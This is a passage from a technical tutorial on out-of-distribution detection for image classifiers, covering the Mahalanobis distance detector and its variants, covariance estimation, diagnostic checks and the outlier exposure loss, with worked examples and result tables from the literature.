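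If $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training images from their own class means equals the number of features. With 512 features the average should be 512, so computing it is a quick test for bugs.

Correct implementations can give different scores for the same image. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, from the public detector library PyTorch-OOD, leaves out the division by $N$ in the covariance and halves the distances. Each choice multiplies every score by a constant, so the ranking of images stays the same. The library also reverses the sign, so a high score means OOD.

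Before inverting the matrix, PyTorch-OOD adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry. This lets the inversion succeed even if some feature is constant across the training set. But the constant feature then gets a very large weight, so if it activates even slightly in a test image, it can dominate the distance. Dropping constant features before fitting is safer.

### The Gaussian argument

Lee and colleagues motivated the score with Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classification method. They assumed that the features of each class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes have the same covariance $\Sigma$. The log-density under class $c$ is then $-\tfrac12 d_c^2$ plus a constant, so $M(x)$ ranks images by their log-density under the nearest class.

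Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities. Write $p(c)$ for the share of images that belong to class $c$. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

$$\log\big[p(h\,|\,c)\,p(c)\big] = -\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log p(c) + \text{constant}$$

The term $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over classes. This leaves

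$$p(c\,|\,h) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top h + b_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j^\top h + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log p(c)$$

which is the softmax formula applied to ordinary logits.

The cancelled term is useless for choosing between classes, but a detector needs it to tell how far the features are from all the classes. Take a single feature and two equally common classes, with means −2 and 2 and a variance of 1:

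| Feature value | Top softmax probability | Squared distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0 |
| 10 | almost exactly 100% | 64 |

The MSP ranks the image at 10 as the most likely of the three to be ID, although it is eight standard deviations from the nearest class. The Mahalanobis score ranks it last. The Mahalanobis score also penalises the image at 0 less than the MSP does. That image is halfway between the two classes and could easily be a difficult ID image.

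The derivation shows that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian classes. For example, if the features are uniformly distributed and each point's class is drawn at random using probabilities from a softmax formula, that softmax classifier gives exactly the right probabilities even though the classes aren't Gaussian. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the Gaussian model as making stronger assumptions than logistic regression, the two-class version of a softmax classifier.

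There are specific reasons to doubt that features from real networks fit the detector's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share a covariance. A ResNet's final features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative, whereas a Gaussian gives negative values some probability. Kamoi and Kobayashi add that a softmax layer compares features largely by their angle, so the classes tend to spread outwards from the origin in different directions, which makes them unlikely to share a covariance.

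Lee and colleagues claimed only that the features "might" be Gaussian, and their evidence was indirect. They classified test images by the nearest class mean, using the Mahalanobis distance, and compared the accuracy with that of the original softmax layer:

| Network | Dataset | Softmax accuracy | Nearest-mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 77.9% |
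| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| ResNet, 101 layers | ImageNet | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 68.7% | 63.3% |

The means keep most of the information about the classes. But nearest-mean classification can be accurate with many kinds of non-Gaussian clusters, so we can infer little from these figures about the density far from the means, where outliers should be. The reviewer who asked about the shared covariance also complained that the paper never analysed the Gaussian assumption.

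The detector can still be useful when an assumption behind it is false. The score works whenever outliers tend to be farther from the nearest mean than in-distribution images are, and only experiments can show whether that is true.

### Input preprocessing on the distance

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the basic score. One is ODIN's input step with a different target. After finding the nearest class $\hat c$, they shift every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance:

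$$\tilde x = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x d_{\hat c}^2(x)\big)$$

They then run $\tilde x$ through the network and compute its distance to the nearest mean, which may now belong to another class.

As with ODIN, the step helps only if it reduces the distance more for ID images than for outliers, and it isn't obvious why it should. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the features is $2\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_{\hat c})$, which grows with the distance. If pixels affected the features of both kinds of image in the same way, the step would tend to move outliers closer by more and narrow the gap. Any benefit must therefore come from differences in how the network responds to pixel changes, or from effects that a first-order approximation misses. The paper reports the benefit without explaining it, which the reviewer also criticised.

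### The layer ensemble

The other refinement combines scores from several layers. The last hidden layer keeps mainly the information that separates the training classes, while earlier layers keep more detail about the image. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 often detected Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images better than the last hidden layer did.

The full method works as follows:

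1. At the end of each block of layers, average every channel of the feature map over all positions. This turns a three-dimensional array into a list with one number per channel.
2. Compute class means and a shared covariance for each of these layers, using the training images.
3. For a test image, apply the input step separately for each layer $\ell$ and compute that layer's score $M_\ell(x)$.
4. Add up the scores with a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer: $$M_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$$

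The weights come from a logistic regression that predicts whether an image is ID or OOD from its layer scores, so fitting it requires examples of both. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same outlier dataset they tested on. They used the same images to choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

Wide layers would dominate an unweighted sum, because squared distances grow with the number of features. A layer with 512 channels has an average squared distance of about 512 on its training images, while one with 64 channels averages about 64. The regression corrects for this and can give a weight near zero to a layer that doesn't help detection.

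The ensemble assumes Gaussian features at every layer, and the NIPS reviewer expected this assumption to be least plausible in the early layers. The ensemble also takes more compute than ODIN. With the input step, each layer in the ensemble needs its own backward pass and second forward pass, though these only cover the network up to that layer.

The same reviewer had a more serious objection to fitting anything on known outliers, because the task then becomes ordinary two-class classification. Liang and colleagues had also tuned ODIN on known outliers, but ODIN has only a temperature and an $\varepsilon$ to choose. The Mahalanobis detector's layer weights let it adapt much more closely to one particular kind of outlier.

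### How much each part contributes

Lee and colleagues tested the detector's parts separately on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers. "Outliers caught" is 100% minus the FPR95 in the ODIN tables.

| Score | Outliers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Distance with input step | 92.3% | 98.3% |
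| Distance with layer ensemble | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Distance with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance performs better than the MSP but clearly worse than ODIN. It misses 45.5% of the house numbers, while ODIN misses 13.5%. So measuring distance in the final feature space, the best-known part of the method, doesn't explain the full method's advantage over ODIN on this test.

The comparison is a little unfair to the plain distance, which has no settings to tune, while ODIN's settings were tuned on images of house numbers. The distance with the input step is a closer match for ODIN, because both then use the final layer's output, change the pixels and have an $\varepsilon$ tuned on outliers. With the input step, the distance catches 92.3% of outliers, compared with 86.6% for ODIN. This difference is much smaller than the one between the full method and the MSP.

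Either refinement alone beats ODIN, and together they reduce the misses to 3.6%. But much of this improvement depends on tuning with the right outliers, since the full method catches only 75.8% of house numbers when it is tuned on adversarial images instead. The ablation also covers only one network and one set of outliers, so the parts could rank differently on others.

### The 2018 results

The main experiments used two networks, three training sets and three outlier sets for each, which makes 18 combinations. With settings tuned on the matching outliers, the full Mahalanobis method caught more outliers than ODIN in all 18. These are some of the results:

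| Network | Trained on | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 40.2% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 26.7% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 17.6% | 42.6% | 86.6% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 16.7% | 41.2% | 91.4% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7% | 72.5% | 97.1% |
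| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet | house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 79.8% | 98.4% |

The paper's introduction highlights the CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN scenes as outliers, where ODIN caught 45.6% of the outliers and the Mahalanobis detector caught 90.9%. The advantage was much smaller where ODIN already did well. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with LSUN, the Mahalanobis detector caught one percentage point more, and ODIN's AUPR with outliers as the positive class was 0.1 points higher.

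ODIN may also have been at a slight disadvantage. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, MSP caught 17.6% in Lee and colleagues' tests, almost the same as the 17.8% Liang and colleagues had reported a year earlier. But Lee and colleagues' version of ODIN caught only 42.6%, against 55.7% in the ODIN paper. The Mahalanobis detector caught 86.6%, so a weak reproduction of ODIN can't account for the whole gap.

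The choice of outliers is a bigger limitation. None of the 18 combinations pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test on which ODIN had barely improved on the MSP. The results are good evidence that the method can separate photographs from house numbers, or objects from scenes, when it has samples of both, but the experiments don't test it on unfamiliar objects that closely resemble the training classes.

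Lee and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 ResNets on fewer images, or with random labels on some of them. The Mahalanobis detector kept a high AUROC while the MSP and ODIN got worse. Another NIPS reviewer called this comparison unfair, because a badly trained classifier will inevitably give poor softmax confidences. The objection is reasonable, but someone who has to train on noisy labels would still want to know which detector loses less accuracy.

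Later methods improved on these numbers under similar conditions. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) replaced the Mahalanobis distance with another measure of distance between distributions. They reported that, when their detector was tuned on outliers, the average share of outliers caught was 11.2% higher than with the Mahalanobis detector.

### Adding new classes

Because the detector stores each class as a mean, it can take on a new class without any retraining of the network. Given labelled images of the new class, Lee and colleagues compute their mean $\hat\mu_{K+1}$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_{K+1}$, then update the shared covariance:

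$$\hat\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{K}{K+1}\hat\Sigma + \frac{1}{K+1}\hat\Sigma_{K+1}$$

This gives every class equal weight, however many images it has. Nearest-mean classification then covers all $K+1$ classes.

In one test, the network learned half of the CIFAR-100 classes through standard training, and the detector then added the rest one at a time. The score was the area under the curve of accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. The Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for nearest-mean classification with Euclidean distance and 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained on a small memory of old images. When the new classes came from 100 ImageNet categories, the scores fell to 22.1%, 17.1% and 15.6%, respectively.

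Someone has to supply the new class's images and label, because the procedure can't determine whether a group of flagged images forms a class.

### Adversarial images

Lee and colleagues also used the method to detect adversarial images. They tested it against four standard attacks on two networks and three datasets, and compared it mainly with LID, a score based on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours in feature space. When the tuning set included the attack being tested, the Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 tests. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for LID. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 93.9% when tuned only on a simpler attack.

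Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with LID for a classifier that detects malaria parasites in microscope images of blood cells. The Mahalanobis detector again outperformed LID on the same four attacks. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the results table gives identical AUROC figures for two different networks.

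These experiments mostly used attacks that target the classifier and ignore the detector. One NIPS reviewer, who otherwise liked the paper, predicted that the adversarial results were "unlikely to stay true for a long time". Lee and colleagues did try one attack on the detector itself, using noise-like images optimised to have a small Mahalanobis distance, and their method still separated these from CIFAR-10 images better than the alternatives did. But these images look nothing like photographs, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method detects subtle changes to real ones.

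Later evaluations don't support the claim in general. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a competing detector, reports that the Mahalanobis method fails on a mixture of adversarial images that fool the classifier with varying confidence. *AEGIS* (2026) describes Mahalanobis and LID detectors as promising in controlled settings but often weaker on deeper networks and complex data. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector caught every attack when the adversary was unaware of it, but none when the adversary took it into account.

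## When Mahalanobis distance fails, and the repairs

Two ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy can give the Mahalanobis detector very different error rates. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared two vision transformers, a SwinV2 that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly and an ordinary ViT that classifies 84.5% correctly. With ID as the positive class, the detector's FPR95 was 58.2% on the SwinV2 and 31.3% on the ViT. Both tests used the same outliers, which came from NINCO, a dataset cleaned of ImageNet classes.

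The difference comes from how each network spreads out its features, and much of it is visible in ID data.

### Detection without class labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi tested whether the detector needs the classes at all. Their marginal Mahalanobis distance fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and ignores the labels:

$$d_0^2(x) = \big(h(x)-\hat\mu_0\big)^\top \hat\Sigma_0^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_0\big)$$

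Here $\hat\mu_0$ is the mean of all the features and $\hat\Sigma_0$ is their covariance around it. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers, the marginal distance had an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as the original class-by-class distance. With the input step and layer ensemble added, both reached 99.1%.

They also defined a partial distance, which sums the terms $y_j^2/\lambda_j$ over only some eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The nine eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues explain about 70% of the variance.

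| Directions used | AUROC against house numbers | Accuracy at classifying CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| The 9 with the most variance | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| The other 503 | 94.1% | 20.5% |

The two columns use slightly different directions, because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class means in the detection test but not in the classification test. The difference hardly matters, since the marginal distance over its own 503 low-variance directions also had an AUROC of 93.9%.

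So the directions that are nearly useless for classification are enough for detection. This weakens the Gaussian derivation as an explanation of the method's success, because in that derivation the score is a by-product of classifying well. It also suggests that Mahalanobis distance and ODIN detect different signals. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the marginal distance, the AUROC for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the out-of-distribution images, rose from 97.7% to 99.4%.

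But these outliers are all fairly far from the training classes, and class labels do matter for near outliers. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested the marginal distance on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Its AUROC was 52.9%, barely better than guessing, while the original distance reached 74.9%.

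### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues then measured distances in the same Wide ResNet one direction at a time. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means than the ID images were. In the remaining directions, the two groups had similar distances. This is the reverse of the house-number result, where the low-variance directions were enough to separate the two groups. Because the Mahalanobis distance sums over every direction, the uninformative ones add noise that can hide the difference.

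A partial distance over the top directions helps, but someone has to choose how many to keep. The best choice, 76, gave an AUROC of 79.7%, and Ren and colleagues found it by searching on the test itself. They proposed subtracting the marginal distance instead, which needs no such choice:

$$d_{\text{rel},c}^2(x) = d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x), \qquad M_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_c d_{\text{rel},c}^2(x)$$

Up to constants, this score ranks images by the ratio of their density under the nearest class to their density under the background Gaussian. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so their distances cancel.

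A simulation from the same paper makes a convenient example. Two classes have 1,024 features each. The first feature has mean −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the other 1,023 features have mean 0 in both. Every feature has a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class. The outliers differ only in the first feature, where their means are −3 and 3. Suppose an ID image has a first feature of 1 and happens to be a little noisy in the rest, while an outlier has a first feature of 3 and is a little less noisy than average:

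| Squared distance | ID image | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| To nearest class, first feature | 0 | 64 |
| To nearest class, other 1,023 features | 1,070 | 1,000 |
| To nearest class, total | 1,070 | 1,064 |
| To background Gaussian, total | 1,070.9 | 1,008.5 |
| Relative distance | −0.9 | 55.5 |

The ordinary distance ranks the outlier as more familiar. The relative distance separates the two images easily because it subtracts the distance to the background Gaussian, which includes the same 1,070 and 1,000, so these amounts cancel. Over the whole simulation, the AUROC was 83.1% for the ordinary distance and 100% for the relative one.

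The gains on real images were smaller. These are AUROC figures for near outliers:

| Network | ID images | Outliers | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 81.8% | – |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 91.2% | – |
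| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

On the Wide ResNets, the repair mostly brings the Mahalanobis detector level with the MSP baseline. It helps CLIP much more. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to tell the CIFAR classes apart, so many of its features are probably irrelevant to those classes. On the fine-tuned ViT, the subtraction makes detection slightly worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

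The subtraction also makes far outliers harder to detect. The background covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$ equals the within-class covariance $\hat\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means, and $K$ means differ from their average in at most $K-1$ directions. The relative distance therefore depends on the features only through the $K-1$ linear combinations that separate the classes. For a CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, this leaves nine numbers and discards most of the information that was used to detect house numbers.

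With a thousand classes the loss is less drastic, but it can still occur. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured both distances on a large ViT trained on ImageNet. The relative distance lowered the FPR95 from 32.2% to 27.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD set, but raised it from 20.5% to 29.9% on textures.

### Feature length and normalisation

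Neither problem explains why the SwinV2 did so much worse than the ViT. Müller and Hein traced that difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\lVert h(x)\rVert$. If a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, the squared lengths would normally cluster around $\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ plus the sum of the variances. They drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2 and compared their lengths with those of the real features. The real lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them.

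This can make images with short feature vectors look in-distribution (ID). If an image's features are all close to zero, its squared distance to class $c$ is about $\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$, whatever the image shows. Suppose a class mean lies 10 units from zero along one direction. With a shared variance of 1 in that direction, the squared distance is 100. If varying feature lengths inflate the variance to 25, the squared distance drops to 4, and the image looks ID. On the SwinV2, images with short feature vectors tended to get small distances whether they were ID or not. Black and other single-colour images often activate a network weakly, which is probably why Mahalanobis detectors can miss them.

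The repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

The means and covariance have to come from normalised training features too. There is nothing to tune and no need to retrain the network. Müller and Hein tried it on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives FPR95 with ID as the positive class, averaged over five outlier sets:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
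|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2, base | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2, large | 27.8% | 18.8% | 25.8% | 23.0% |
| EVA02, large | 19.7% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 90.2% | 63.7% |
| ViT, large, "augreg" training | 21.0% | 23.9% | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |

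Normalising the features made the ordinary Mahalanobis distance worse on only three of the 44 networks, the standard ResNet-50 and two ViTs trained with augreg, a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The two ViTs' feature lengths already roughly matched those expected from a Gaussian. Subtracting the background distance after normalising the features makes the average result worse.

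The improvement was even clearer on blank and noisy images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. A ViT based on CLIP failed 14 tests with the ordinary distance and none after normalisation. On CIFAR-100, normalisation cut the average FPR95 across eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

### Which feature spaces suit the detector

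Janiak and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distances on more than twenty pretrained transformer networks. The networks differed in architecture, size, pretraining data and whether they had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used ImageNet for the ID images and the same five outlier sets as Müller and Hein.

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 25.3% on the best backbone and 56.5% on the worst. Classification accuracy predicted FPR95 poorly. A BEiTv2 network with 85.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 40.2%, while a ViT with 78.5% accuracy had 35.7%. Fine-tuning that ViT on ImageNet had lowered its FPR95 from 53.2%.

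The backbones also differed in which directions were most useful for detecting outliers. Some came close to their best detection performance with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. On the ViT without fine-tuning, the low-variance directions contributed most. So directions that work well for one network may not work well for another, even with the same outliers.

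Two properties of the ID features together predicted detection performance. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions the data fill around a typical point. If $r_j$ is the distance from a feature vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

averaged over the dataset, with $k=50$. The other is how quickly the within-class variances shrink. Janiak and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ from largest to smallest, fit a straight line to their logarithms and take its slope, $s$. If each eigenvalue is 1% smaller than the one before, $|s|$ is about 0.01.

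Backbones with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95. A feature space can therefore have many local dimensions and still suit the detector if its within-class variances shrink slowly enough. This correlation comes from a couple of dozen ImageNet transformers, so it can help compare backbones but doesn't give a cut-off for rejecting one.

Janiak and colleagues also generalised normalisation by introducing an exponent $\beta$:

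$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Dividing a feature vector $h$ by $\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert h\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Vectors of length 4 and 16 keep those lengths at $\beta=0$, become 2 and 4 at $\beta=0.5$, and both become 1 at $\beta=1$. Mahalanobis++ uses $\beta=1$. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates the difference in length.

To choose $\beta$ without outliers, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ for a range of values between −2 and 2 and look for a turning point inside the range. If there are several, they take the one farthest from the average of the two endpoints. For most backbones the curve rises and then falls, so the rule picks the highest $m|s|$, although low values were better in the comparison between backbones. They acknowledge that a pattern across models needn't hold within one. Their explanation involves how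 much the logarithm of the distance varies among ID images, but the formula they fitted to this variation tracked it only moderately, with a median rank correlation of 0.54, so the rule is best treated as empirical.

Searching for $\beta$ improves only slightly on plain normalisation to unit length ($\beta=1$), so unit length is the sensible default and the search is optional. Across 21 backbones, the average FPR95 was 40.4% for the ordinary distance, 37.6% for $\beta=1$ and 37.2% for the selected $\beta$. The selected value beat $\beta=1$ on 13 backbones, tied on two and lost on six. On a large EVA02 network, the selected $\beta$ raised the FPR95 to 40.2%, from 37.0% with unchanged features.

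### Estimating the covariance

All of these distances need the inverse of a covariance matrix, and that inverse is sensitive to small errors in the matrix. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures this sensitivity. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0.0001, the condition number is 40,000, and a displacement of only 0.1 in the last direction adds 100 to the squared distance. A small error in the smallest eigenvalue therefore makes the whole score wrong.

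With too few images, the small eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ are unreliable. With $N$ images in $K$ classes, $\hat\Sigma$ has at most $N-K$ nonzero eigenvalues, so inverting it with 512 features and ten classes requires at least 522 images. A good estimate requires many more. If Gaussian features had a true variance of 1 in every direction, 5,000 images would typically give eigenvalues from about 0.46 to 1.74, and 50,000 images would narrow that range to between 0.81 and 1.21. The class means are also noisy when there are many classes with few images each.

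*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Mahalanobis distance performs worse when training data are scarce. It had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets with full training sets, but on only three with a tenth of the training data. The paper attributes the drop to the covariance estimate, but its experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of less training data on the network's features. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is still 5,000 images, so poor features may contribute at least as much.

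Having many classes can also cause trouble. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and others for the claim that Mahalanobis distance ran into numerical problems at 1,000 classes, but they don't describe the cause. Near-constant or duplicated features are a plausible cause, especially with 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits. A shortage of images is unlikely to be the cause, because ImageNet has more than a million. Müller and Hein, and later Janiak and colleagues, fitted the detector to ImageNet's thousand classes on dozens of networks, so the problem is avoidable.

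If the covariance matrix has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives the other directions a weight of zero. The detector then misses an outlier that differs from the training images only in directions where they never varied. A direction whose eigenvalue is just above the cut-off for zero still gets a very large weight. Kamoi and Kobayashi avoided the instability in their partial distances by projecting the features onto the chosen directions before computing the distance.

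Shrinkage keeps every direction but limits the extreme weights, by mixing the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\text{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\text{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. For the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.0001, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 reduces the condition number from 40,000 to about 237. At $\alpha=1$ the score ranks images by ordinary Euclidean distance. A large $\alpha$ therefore suppresses the low-variance directions that worked so well against house numbers. Janiak and colleagues regularise their covariance to keep it invertible but don't report how this affects detection, so $\alpha$ is best kept small and chosen by the likelihood of held-out ID features.

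Shrinkage also adapts to the scale of the features, unlike adding a fixed amount to the diagonal. After normalisation, the variances of 1,024 features sum to at most 1, so they average less than 0.001. The 0.000001 that PyTorch-OOD adds to the diagonal could then be larger than some of the eigenvalues.

### Checks on ID data

The following checks need only labelled ID images, including some that were not used to train the network or fit the detector. They test whether the features satisfy the detector's assumptions, but they can't predict how closely future outliers will resemble the training classes.

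1. Compute the average squared distance of held-out images from their own class means, and compare it with the number of features, which is the average for the training images. With 512 Gaussian features and 5,000 training images in ten classes, estimation error alone raises the held-out average to about 573. A much higher figure suggests that the network has fitted its training images too tightly or that the features have heavy tails.

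2. Compute the condition number. If it approaches ten million, 32-bit arithmetic can't invert the matrix reliably. Switch to 64-bit, remove constant features and consider shrinkage.

3. Draw artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and compare their lengths with the real ones. Then plot length against distance for the held-out images. If the real lengths vary much more, or longer vectors consistently get larger distances, normalise the features and repeat the check.

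4. Subtract the class means and compare the features' quantiles with a Gaussian's along a few directions. On the SwinV2, Müller and Hein found much heavier tails than a Gaussian has, and normalisation brought them closer.

5. Measure how far each class's covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$ departs from the shared one. Müller and Hein use $$\frac{2\,\text{tr}(A^2)+\text{tr}(A)^2}{d(d+2)}, \qquad A=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\Sigma_c-\hat\Sigma)\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$$ averaged over classes. A class with 50% more variance than the shared estimate in every direction scores 0.25. The SwinV2 averaged 0.26 before normalisation and 0.12 after it, while an augreg ViT scored 0.05 both times.

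6. Set the threshold to reject 5% of held-out images and count the classes they come from. On the SwinV2, the rejected images came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. Rejecting 5% of the 50,000 validation images at random would hit about 920. A low count means that the detector raises its false alarms on particular classes, whose images it will keep flagging in use.

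## Training with outlier exposure and choosing the outliers

Outlier exposure (OE) changes the network's weights, whereas ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector use a trained network as it is. OE adds unlabelled outlier images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. At test time the score is the ordinary maximum softmax probability (MSP), so detection needs one forward pass.

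Hendrycks and colleagues hypothesized that a network trained to make low-confidence predictions on many kinds of unfamiliar images would also do so on kinds it had never seen. They didn't intend the auxiliary outliers to be samples of what the classifier will encounter in use, because nobody knows that in advance.

### The loss

The network minimises a sum of two averages, one over labelled ID images $(x, y)$ and one over auxiliary outliers $x'$:

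$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};p(x'))\big], \qquad H(\mathcal{U};p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ to the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose a ten-class network gives an auxiliary outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. The outlier's cost is

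$$\frac{-\ln 0.91 - 9\ln 0.01}{10} = 4.15$$

A uniform prediction gives the minimum loss, $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so it isn't a problem if this term levels off slightly above 2.30 during training. Almost all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities.

The derivative of the outlier term with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. In the example, this is 0.81 for the top class and −0.09 for each of the others, so gradient descent lowers the top logit and raises the rest until they are all equal. In code, the term is safest to compute as the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, minus the mean logit, because this avoids taking the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero.

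### What the loss rewards

Let $r(x)$ be the density of image $x$ among the auxiliary outliers divided by its density among the ID images, and let $q_c(x)$ be the true probability that an ID image looking like $x$ belongs to class $c$. If the network could fit any function, the loss would be lowest at

$$p_c(x) = \frac{q_c(x) + \lambda r(x)/K}{1 + \lambda r(x)}$$

With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and an image whose class is unambiguous, the best top probability depends on $r$ as follows:

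| Density among outliers ÷ density among ID images | Best top probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% |
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 25.0% |
| 100 | 11.8% |

OE therefore makes the MSP a score for separating ID images from the *auxiliary images*. The loss sets no target for images unlike both sets, so the network's output on them depends on how it generalises. This is why the choice of auxiliary set gets so much attention.

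### The recipe

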